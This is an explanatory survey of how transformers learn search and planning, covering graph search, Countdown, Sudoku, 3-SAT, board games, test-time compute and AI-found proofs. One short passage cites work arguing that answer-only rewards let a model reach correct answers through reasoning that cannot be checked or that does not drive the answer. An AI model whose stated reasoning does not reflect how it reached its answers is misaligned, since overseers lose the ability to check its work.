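Changing what the model predicts during training can also help. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several future tokens at every position, though the models still wrote one token at a time in tests. On path-star graphs with two arms, predicting two tokens ahead raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. On 3-SAT, where the model had to write a satisfying assignment, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training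 to 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven. On Countdown, a number puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Huang and colleagues found that in the path-star models that predicted two tokens, the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the point that leads to it. The extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, so it can learn its part before the second layer works. Another method trains the network to predict its own next internal vector. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that this method succeeded on every path-star graph tested, unlike the multi-token methods in the same comparison.

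### The search inside a trained network

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) used more varied graphs, with one-way links and no loops. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a path between them without writing out any steps first. At each position in the prompt, it could attend to later text as well as earlier text, which makes the task easier than it is for a normal language model.

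In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away. A six-layer transformer trained on such graphs did poorly when it had to look further ahead. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which every distance was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. After training on 883 million of these examples, the same small network was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points.

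To find out how it worked, they altered attention weights and parts of the input and recorded which changes affected the answer. For most graphs, they could reconstruct a procedure they call path merging. The vector for each point stores the set of points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges this set with the sets stored for points further along. This is the doubling trick from earlier, and the network learned it from examples alone.

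The network didn't always merge the largest sets available, because it had more layers than it needed for its training graphs. That may be why a model trained on up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

For eight-layer networks, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues then kept the graphs at 31 points and made the networks larger, but found no consistent relation between a network's size and how much training it needed.

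Writing out the search meant that the model had to predict only the next move of a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can and then backtracks. That made three layers enough for every graph size tested, but larger graphs still took more training. Larger models learned from fewer examples, though each example took so much more computation that total computation went up.

Saparov and colleagues concluded in 2024 that standard training would not produce robust search, though they left open whether much larger models or gradually increasing the difficulty would help. Later experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that easy examples are important. Saparov's training data mixed short and long searches, so the network could learn a short search first and then extend it. This explains why Saparov's networks could look at least 15 steps ahead, while Xu's stopped at three.

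*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves that training can find depth-first search in a two-layer transformer. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to neighbours the search hasn't visited, and another gives a lower score to the point the search came from. The model therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise backtracks. The training data came from a single small graph with randomly renumbered points, but the learned rule works on every graph with the same number of points. In a test with 16 points, the model eventually chose a valid move at all 64,325 positions from 300 random graphs.

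In their proof, Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer themselves, trained only part of the second, and chose its starting values and the training graph to suit the task. The proof therefore shows that training can find the procedure, but not that it will under ordinary conditions. Depth-first search on a graph is also much easier than 3-SAT, because it follows each link at most once in each direction.

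### Learning from mistakes in a search

Most training texts contain finished solutions without the failed attempts that came before. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do better when their training texts also include the failed attempts. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines all the given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target number.

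*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10:

1. Try 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. The search tries 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7. Both miss the target, so it goes back.
2. Try 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so it goes back again.
3. Try 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. Then 5 + 5 = 10.

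A clean solution contains only the third attempt, while a search record contains all three. A model that learns from clean solutions has to find the right first operation immediately, as it does with the first choice on a path-star graph, but one that learns from search records can begin with a wrong operation and recover.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter models on 500,000 problems with four numbers. They used only the best solutions for one model and records from 12 simple search programs for the other. Only about 57% of those records reached the target, but the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on the best solutions.

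The search space here is small. Gandhi and colleagues count 24 possible operations on four numbers, then 12 on three and 4 on two, or 1,152 sequences in all. Search records are still long, reaching up to 60,000 tokens with five numbers.

Lucas Lehnert and colleagues introduced Searchformer in the same year. They trained it on records of A*, a search method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Gandhi and colleagues say Searchformer was meant to imitate A* closely and then make it more efficient, whereas they wanted their own model to find new strategies. Their model's searches didn't closely match those of any one program in its training data.

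Models can sometimes do without the failed attempts if the training texts give the steps in a helpful order. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained transformers on Sudokus. When the training solutions listed the cells from top left to bottom right, the model filled 58.64% of the cells correctly but solved only 7.2% of the puzzles. It had to fill the first blank cell correctly before writing any of the others, though that cell may depend on many of them.

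They then trained a model on the same kind of puzzles with the cells in the order a solving program had filled them, easiest first. This model solved 87.18% of puzzles. Keeping the five most probable partial solutions at each step, instead of one, raised the score to 94.21%. When the program chose each cell and the model supplied only the digit, 99.02% of the digits were correct. Finding a cell that the model could fill next was therefore harder than working out its digit.

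The training texts never listed which digits were still possible in each cell, but Shah and colleagues could read much of this information from the network's vectors. The model learned to make deductions in a good order, but it never had to backtrack because the researchers had kept only puzzles that their solver could finish with seven standard strategies and no guessing.

### Filling in the answer in any order

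Discrete diffusion models can write tokens in orders other than left to right. They are trained to fill in randomly chosen tokens that have been hidden in a text. To answer a question, the model starts with all the answer's positions blank and fills them in over several passes, often beginning with the positions where it is most confident.

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with autoregressive ones. The Countdown scores are for 85-million-parameter models trained on the same problems.

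| Task | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, three numbers | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, four numbers | 45.8% | 91.5% |
| Countdown, five numbers | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Sudoku | 20.7% | 100% |

A diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every Sudoku in the test, while an autoregressive LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. The diffusion models also did better on 3-SAT, by a margin that grew with the number of variables. The 3-SAT formulas had at most nine variables, so each had at most 512 possible assignments.

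The autoregressive models often began with steps that could not lead to the answer, and this became clear only later. Asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, one model wrote 51 − 40 = 11 and 16 × 4 = 64, and then, incorrectly, 11 + 64 = 87. In Countdown with four numbers, that model made calculation errors in 0.2% of its first equations and 48.9% of its last ones.

Much of the difference on Sudoku may come from the order in which the models fill in the cells. Ye and colleagues' autoregressive models had to fill in the grid row by row, and Shah and colleagues' model also did badly in that order. The two groups used different puzzles and amounts of training, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but an autoregressive model can clearly do far better than 20.7% with a helpful order.

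Order is only part of the explanation. When Ye and colleagues had their diffusion model fill every position in a single pass, it still solved 75% of the four-number Countdown problems. Training with random gaps also gives the model many easier versions of each problem, because part of the answer is often already visible. Frydenlund's changes to the path-star task help in the same way.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* that diffusion models fill in the path through a path-star graph from the goal back to the start. Autoregressive models could also learn the task, but the number of examples they needed grew much faster with graph size. The difference disappeared when both kinds of model had to write the path backwards, which is easy, or give only the first choice, which is hard.

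### Rewards for correct answers

All these methods need texts that contain the solution, and some need a record of how a program found it. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs only problems and a way to check the answers. The model writes several attempts, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025).

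An attempt can earn the full reward whatever order or method it uses, even if it includes dead ends. On a path-star graph, a model will succeed more often when it happens to write the path backwards before answering, so training will make it do this more often.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding the final answer doesn't ensure that people can check the model's reasoning, or that the answer depends on that reasoning.

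The method also needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. If it guesses assignments at random for a 100-variable formula with one solution, it will almost certainly never receive a reward. Training therefore has to begin with a model that already succeeds occasionally, or with easier problems.

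In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, the Countdown model could already search. After further training on its own successful attempts or with rewards, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 search programs could solve.

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether such training creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second view. In their tests, models trained with rewards solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved at least as many when given hundreds. This suggests that the original models could already find the solutions but rarely did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the training as finding and reinforcing effective patterns of reasoning, starting from a base model.

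Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion after training for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the original model failed in every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to counting every correct answer as a success, because a model can reach one through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. Their objection matters especially for yes-or-no questions about 3-SAT, where ten random guesses will almost certainly include the right answer, so asking for a satisfying assignment is a better test.

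For long searches, the two views may be hard to tell apart. Suppose a search takes 100 steps, and the original model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It completes the search about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost always fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model completes the search 37% of the time. Training would then have made the whole search practical for a model that could already do each step.

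## Learned guesses in place of search

In the 100-step example, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% cuts the number of attempts needed from about 38,000 to about three. Better guesses replace repeated attempts, so computation during training can replace search when the model answers.

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

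1 − (1 − q)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. The number of candidates affects this average only if the model guesses blindly, because q is then one divided by that number.

A puzzle with 40 yes-or-no choices and a single solution takes about 10^12 attempts to solve by blind guessing. A model that picks the right option with 90% probability at every choice gets all 40 right about 1.5% of the time, so it needs about 70 attempts on average. With 70 attempts it has a 65% chance of at least one success, and with 200 it has a 95% chance.

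| Chance of the right option at each choice | Attempts for 40 choices | For 100 choices | For 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^12 | 10^30 | 10^301 |
| 90% | about 70 | 38,000 | 6 × 10^45 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 23,000 |

At any fixed accuracy below 100%, the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of choices. At 90% accuracy, each added choice multiplies it by 1.11, compared with 2 for blind guessing. To avoid exponential growth, a model has to become more accurate at each choice as the problems get longer.

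The figure of 70 also holds only if the errors are random. If the model is instead more likely to pick the wrong option at the same four choices every time, with only a 10% chance of picking the right one at each, it needs about 440,000 attempts. A program could do better by taking the model's most likely answer and testing every way of changing up to four of its choices, which makes 102,091 candidates. If the model has no chance of picking the right option at even one choice, repeated attempts will never succeed.

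### Following a guide through a tree

Generating complete attempts one at a time repeats work when many of them begin the same way. A search program can instead keep a tree of partial answers and use the model's probabilities to decide which one to extend. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this with a proven limit on the amount of work.

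Always extending the most probable partial answer can fail. If a branch has a probability of 1/2 and then continues forever with only one option at each step, its probability never drops, and the program never leaves it. Orseau and colleagues therefore divide the number of steps taken so far by the probability of the partial answer, and extend the partial answer with the lowest result. If a solution lies d steps deep and the model gives it probability q, the program examines at most about d/q partial answers.

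The proof is that, when the program reaches the solution, each path it has explored is no longer than d/q times that path's probability. The probabilities of separate paths add up to at most 1, so their total length is at most d/q. For the 40 choices at 90%, the limit is about 2,700 partial answers, roughly the same work as 70 complete attempts. The program is guaranteed to stay within this limit, whereas independent attempts can be unlucky and take longer. Independent attempts are better when a problem has many solutions that are each improbable, because the solutions' probabilities add up.

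*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound on this kind of search, so a poor guide makes it slow. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the method to language models, which generate short pieces of reasoning and supply the probabilities.

### When no guide can help

Suppose a lock has 40 switches and its code was chosen by flipping coins. It opens only when every switch is right, and a failed attempt shows only that one combination is wrong. A method of guessing can give some combinations a higher probability only by giving others a lower one, so any method's guess is right once in 2^40 times, averaged over all possible codes. Trying combinations without repeats until the lock opens takes about 5.5 × 10^11 attempts on average. Experience with other locks doesn't help, because their codes are unrelated to this one.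 If the lock clicked whenever a switch moved to its right position, 80 moves would always be enough, because each switch would need at most one move to test it and one to put it back.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give a general formula for how much training can help when a program can check the answers. They prove that, for the best possible solver,

log speed-up = I(h : D)

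Here h is the solution and D is the training data. I(h : D) measures the information they share, which is roughly how many bits shorter a description of h can be for someone who has D. It is zero for the coin-flip lock. In the 40-choice example, the model reduces 10^12 attempts to about 70, a speed-up of about 2^34, so the training data would have to supply about 34 of the 40 bits, leaving the model to guess the other six.

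Achille and Soatto also point out that a solver with unlimited time needs no training, because it can test every candidate. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a good guide. They propose measuring success per unit of time or computation instead.

Unlike the lock, a 3-SAT formula describes its solutions completely, but extracting that information quickly is hard. Suppose a polynomial-time guide gave the solutions of every satisfiable formula a combined probability of at least one in n³. A program could then draw a few times n³ candidates and check each one, which would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Replacing the program's random choices with a fixed list of coin flips for each formula length, as in the circuit for Schöning's walk, would put NP in P/poly. Most specialists doubt that NP is in P/poly, so they expect every fast guide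 to fail on some formulas, but this leaves open how common those formulas are.

### Training against search in Hex

Researchers can use board games to measure how much search better guesses replace. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. DeepMind's AlphaZero method trains a network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, then uses a tree search to improve on those suggestions. The network learns from games the combined system plays against itself.

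Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 such models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest networks had one neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. On the largest board, Jones then varied the number of positions searched per move from one to 512. With ten times as much training, a model could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a search of one position. At that rate, a model with a hundred times as much training could search one position and play as well as a model that searched about 225.

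Because training happens only once while search is repeated at every move, more training can reduce the total compute used. Increasing training tenfold adds nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen fifteenths of all later search compute. The total therefore falls if the later search would otherwise have used more than about ten times the original training compute. Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to deal with only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

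The computation needed to train a perfect player rose sevenfold with each increase in board size, or about 120,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest. Over the same range, the number of ways to make each cell black, white or empty rises from about 20,000 to 4 × 10^38. The growth in computation is exponential in the length of the board's side but subexponential in the number of cells. Seven board sizes are too few to show that this pattern continues, and Jones couldn't check larger ones because the program he used as a perfect opponent is only perfect up to 9 by 9.

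*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later experiments by Neumann and Gros in which playing strength in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, also rose predictably with training computation and network size.

### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to move the whole search into training. They took positions from ten million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This gave 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take one copy of Stockfish more than 24 years to produce. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations.

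To choose a move, the transformer runs once for each legal move, about 30 times, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never explicitly searches the opponent's replies. The largest model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

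The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs and aren't comparable with the Lichess rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one.

| Player | Explicit search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
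| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Making the transformer 30 times larger added 274 Elo points, but the last doubling added only 40. Adding a search of 400 simulations raised the rating of AlphaZero's value network by 478 points and Leela's by 440. The largest transformer was still 412 points below the Stockfish setting that produced its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn to approximate Stockfish's search well but not perfectly.

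In a parallel project, the team behind Leela trained transformers to play strong chess rather than to imitate a search program. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows one of them recognising a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and finding the only move that draws. Conventional search has trouble with such positions because looking a finite number of moves ahead can't show that the defence will last.

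### More parameters or more attempts

For language models, the same choice is between a larger network and more computation for each question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used competition mathematics problems to compare a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times as large. They let the smaller model revise its answers or use a learned scoring model to search among several solutions.

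A fair comparison depends on how much people will use the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, and answering takes about two. If R is the number of tokens a model will generate, divided by the number in its training data, then a model M times smaller can generate

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as many tokens for the same total computation. For M = 14 and the three values that Snell and colleagues tested, this gives:

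| Generated tokens per training token (R) | Extra generation for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The smaller model did better on easy and medium questions, especially when R was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions or when R was high. The 1/q rule may explain this. If a model solves a question one time in five, a few more attempts are enough. If it succeeds one time in a million, 258 attempts have only a 0.03% chance of solving the question, and only a better guide makes much difference.

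More computation can even make a correct answer wrong. Snell and colleagues' revision model changed about 38% of its correct answers to incorrect ones, so they had to choose among all the versions instead of taking the last.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* starts with models that have already been trained. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how to train a model that will make many attempts at each question. With 140 billion operations per generated token, a 70-billion-parameter model can make one attempt, while a one-billion-parameter model can make 70. Using 106 trained models, the researchers found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and a question counted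 as solved if any attempt was right.

The training data must also cover the skills a question needs. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), shorter training examples were enough for small transformers that used more computation at answer time. But when the training data lacked part of what the task required, longer reasoning made the models' errors worse.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

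The simplest way to use a guide is to run the model many times on the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from solving 0.02% of competitive programming problems to solving 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

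Whether a smaller model with more attempts does better than a larger one depends on the task. With the same total computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 always solved a larger share of competition mathematics problems in at least one attempt than the 70-billion version did, while the larger model almost always did better on programming.

A model's average success rate isn't enough to predict how many problems it will solve in repeated attempts, because problems differ in difficulty. A model with a 10% chance on every problem will solve about 65% of them within ten attempts, while one that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest will stay at 10%. In practice, the share of problems solved at least once often rises slowly and steadily over thousands of attempts, as the model finds solutions to harder problems.

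Coverage is useful only if someone can recognise the right attempt. Software faults come with tests, but most mathematics questions have no program that checks the answer. On competition mathematics, the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

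A vote among a model's attempts fails on hard problems because right answers are rare. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 votes for the right answer and 3,000 for the wrong one.

An imperfect checker also becomes less reliable as right answers get rarer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one in every 1,000 wrong answers. If the model is right half the time, almost everything the checker accepts is right. If the model is right once in a million attempts, the checker accepts about 1,000 wrong answers for each right one. A perfect checker does exist for satisfying assignments to a 3-SAT formula.

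### Finding proofs

Mathematical proofs are candidates of the same kind. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean step by step, in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and hardly any of them are proofs. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that if P = NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a short formal one. He adds that AI models are now finding proofs without P = NP.

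The subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT came from such a search. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found its core on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and that its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. If a complete draft of the argument took 10,000 tokens, 14 million tokens would be enough for at most 1,400 drafts. Even if the model was lucky, its guesses must have been far better than blind ones. It could also learn from its failed ideas, whereas the 1/q rule assumes independent attempts.

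Some proofs take much longer to find. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted in August that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten solved problems but hadn't reported how many others it had tried at that price. In September, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI figures that Willison quotes. That is over 9,000 times as many as the 3-SAT algorithm took.

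OpenAI's next release also counted the problems its model failed to solve. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and that the papers cover 372 of them, or just over 9%. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), the model completely solved 63% of those 372, which is about 6% of all the problems, and solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

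OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average, which Leech and colleagues translate very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens. If the unsolved problems took as long, the average including failures was about 32 hours per result.

Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, in which a single object disproves a general claim. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements in some other way, so the model wasn't just testing one object after another.

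Learned guesses also depend on a checker in research mathematics. In the First Proof challenge in early 2026, mathematicians posed ten research problems. The Sociable reports that leading models confidently produced proofs for all ten and that experts accepted two. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* reports that people sometimes chose the best of a few attempts for the company's entry. Epoch AI avoids the problem by limiting its collection of open questions to those whose solutions a computer can verify, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

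By October, Lean had checked complete proofs for 42% of the 372 results. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired fourteen of the other proofs or earlier versions. Lean checks every step of an argument, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

For the problems that the model solved, premise 2 is wrong. Neither the model nor the people who checked its work examined more than a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. But mathematicians choose problems that connect to what they already know, and a model trained on their papers has learned much of the same material. Training text may cover general methods for solving random 3-SAT formulas near the hardest ratio, but otherwise it has far less in common with any particular formula. We therefore can't infer much from success with theorems about how well a model would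 guess such a formula's solution.

The roughly 3,600 problems without a result are also hard to interpret. A model may fail because its chance of writing the proof is too small for the computation it had, or because no proof of manageable length exists. Fortnow, who counts P versus NP among the problems that AI hasn't solved, believes that problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. If he is right, more attempts with the same model would not be enough.

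## How large models do on puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Researchers can make a puzzle slightly harder by adding one variable, house or disk at a time, which they can't do with an open problem in mathematics. This lets them see where a model begins to fail, and a program can check every answer.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on problems whose difficulty can be adjusted. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but almost never got five-digit multiplications right. The paper argues that models piece together fragments of computations from their training instead of following a general procedure. In early 2025, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues published *ZebraLogic*, a set of logic puzzles like Einstein's riddle. The largest have six houses with six attributes each, which allows about 10^17 arrangements. OpenAI's o1 solved nearly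 all the smallest puzzles but fewer than half of those in the group with the largest puzzles.

Larger puzzles like these have more candidate solutions, take more work to solve, and need more text to state and answer, so falling accuracy alone doesn't show which of these causes the errors. Several tests from 2026 were designed to separate the three factors.

### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

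A model can look good at 3-SAT by always answering "satisfiable". Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 models random formulas with 75 variables, and most nearly always answered "satisfiable". Many scored close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable, where nearly every formula has a solution, but most scored close to zero at five or more clauses per variable, where almost no formula has one.

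The researchers then took unsatisfiable formulas and made each one satisfiable with a minimal change, such as negating one variable in one clause. A model gets credit only if it classifies both the original and the changed formula correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" therefore scores 0%, and random guessing averages 25%.

With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right. Models without extended reasoning typically got less than 20%, which is worse than flipping coins. With 50 variables, GPT-5's score fell to 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. The 35% must therefore be based only on the runs that finished, which may have been the easier ones.

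A typical 50-variable formula shouldn't require a very long search. The earlier extrapolation suggests that Pan and colleagues' backtracking transformer would write about 6,400 tokens for one. But that network checks every clause in a single pass, while a general language model may have to write many of those checks out.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 2-SAT, which has as many possible assignments as 3-SAT for the same number of variables. GPT-5 kept a high score up to 50 variables, so the size of the search space can't explain its failures on 3-SAT. Formula length might explain some of them. Random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at only about one clause per variable, so they are probably shorter than the 3-SAT formulas.

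They also translated the 3-SAT formulas into Vertex Cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every link. Each translated problem has the same answer as the original formula, but GPT-5's score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. The usual translation turns 25 variables and 95 clauses into 335 points and 595 links, so the model has far more text to keep track of.

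### Formulas that are hard for a solver

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested whether the formulas that take a solver the most work are also the hardest for language models. Its formulas use odd-and-even conditions like those in Urquhart's proof. Each link in a network is a variable, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Verma chose requirements that contradict each other, so the correct answer is always "unsatisfiable".

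In one group of formulas, the network is a ladder, which is narrow enough to allow a short proof. In the other, the links are tangled, and the length of any proof that works by combining clauses grows exponentially with the size of the network. Both groups have nearly the same number of clauses per variable, but at about 60 variables, a standard solver ran into 51 times as many contradictions on the tangled networks as on the ladders.

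| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled networks, unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladders, unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random clauses, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random clauses, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Two models did better on the ladders and one did worse, with an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. All three did badly on unsatisfiable random formulas, although these had about six clauses per variable and were the easiest for the solver to refute. Mistral scored only 38% on satisfiable formulas, mainly because it gave no verdict on 58% of them.

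The test is weaker than the factor of 51 suggests. The models saw formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, and on those with up to 24, the solver hit only about 3.5 times as many contradictions for the tangled networks as for the ladders. The two Llama models also wrote little, typically between 550 and 1,400 tokens. If a model hardly searches, its performance may not depend on how long a solver would need to search.

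Verma also found that how a formula is written can matter more than its logic. Five of his formulas state that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Llama 3.3 got all five right in their standard form, but its accuracy fell to 7% when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses. The model may have recognised a famous problem rather than worked out the answer. Llama 4 got all five wrong in the standard form, and renaming hardly changed its score.

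A model can even succeed where a search program fails. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible. The study measured problem size by multiplying the height of the stacks, the number of stacks and the number of goals. LAMA, a standard planning program, failed at the smallest sizes tested. Gemini's plans stayed optimal up to a size of about 40,000, and above that it often failed completely. It may have used regularities in the problems that LAMA's general search doesn't look for.

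### Nine kinds of puzzle

In April, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026). They set the puzzles at five or six levels of difficulty and used a program to check each answer. They defined a collapse as a model's failure to give a complete, readable answer within its token limit.

| Puzzle | Levels that models passed |
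|---|---|
| Satisfiability | GPT-5 Pro passed all six, and most others failed from level 3 |
| Tower of Hanoi | All passed levels 1 and 2, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Measuring water with two jugs | All passed level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | All passed level 3, and only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed level 1, and none passed a higher level |

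GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, but no model was best at everything. The low Sudoku scores may partly reflect the answer format, because models had to return the grid as a string of 81 digits. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved four of five hard puzzles in Solo, a version of Sudoku, but failed all five easy ones after writing only about 800 tokens on each. Difficulty therefore can't be the only cause of errors there either.

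Utsho and colleagues expected that as puzzles get harder, a model that truly reasons would get worse gradually and one that matches patterns would fail suddenly. They observed sudden failures and concluded that the models rely on brittle heuristics. But a sound procedure with occasional slips can produce the same result. If each move is right 99% of the time, a model will solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, but with eight disks (255 moves) only 8% of the time.

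GPT-5.5, released later than any of these six models, solved 87.6% of the easier combinatorial problems by Pati and colleagues and 66.9% of the harder ones, both without tools.

A small neural network can solve Sudokus. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) introduced the solver that Komissarov studied. It has 800,000 parameters, was trained only on Sudokus, and solves 99.999% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Accuracy fell to 48% when the network ran through its layers once per step instead of 16 times.

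### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

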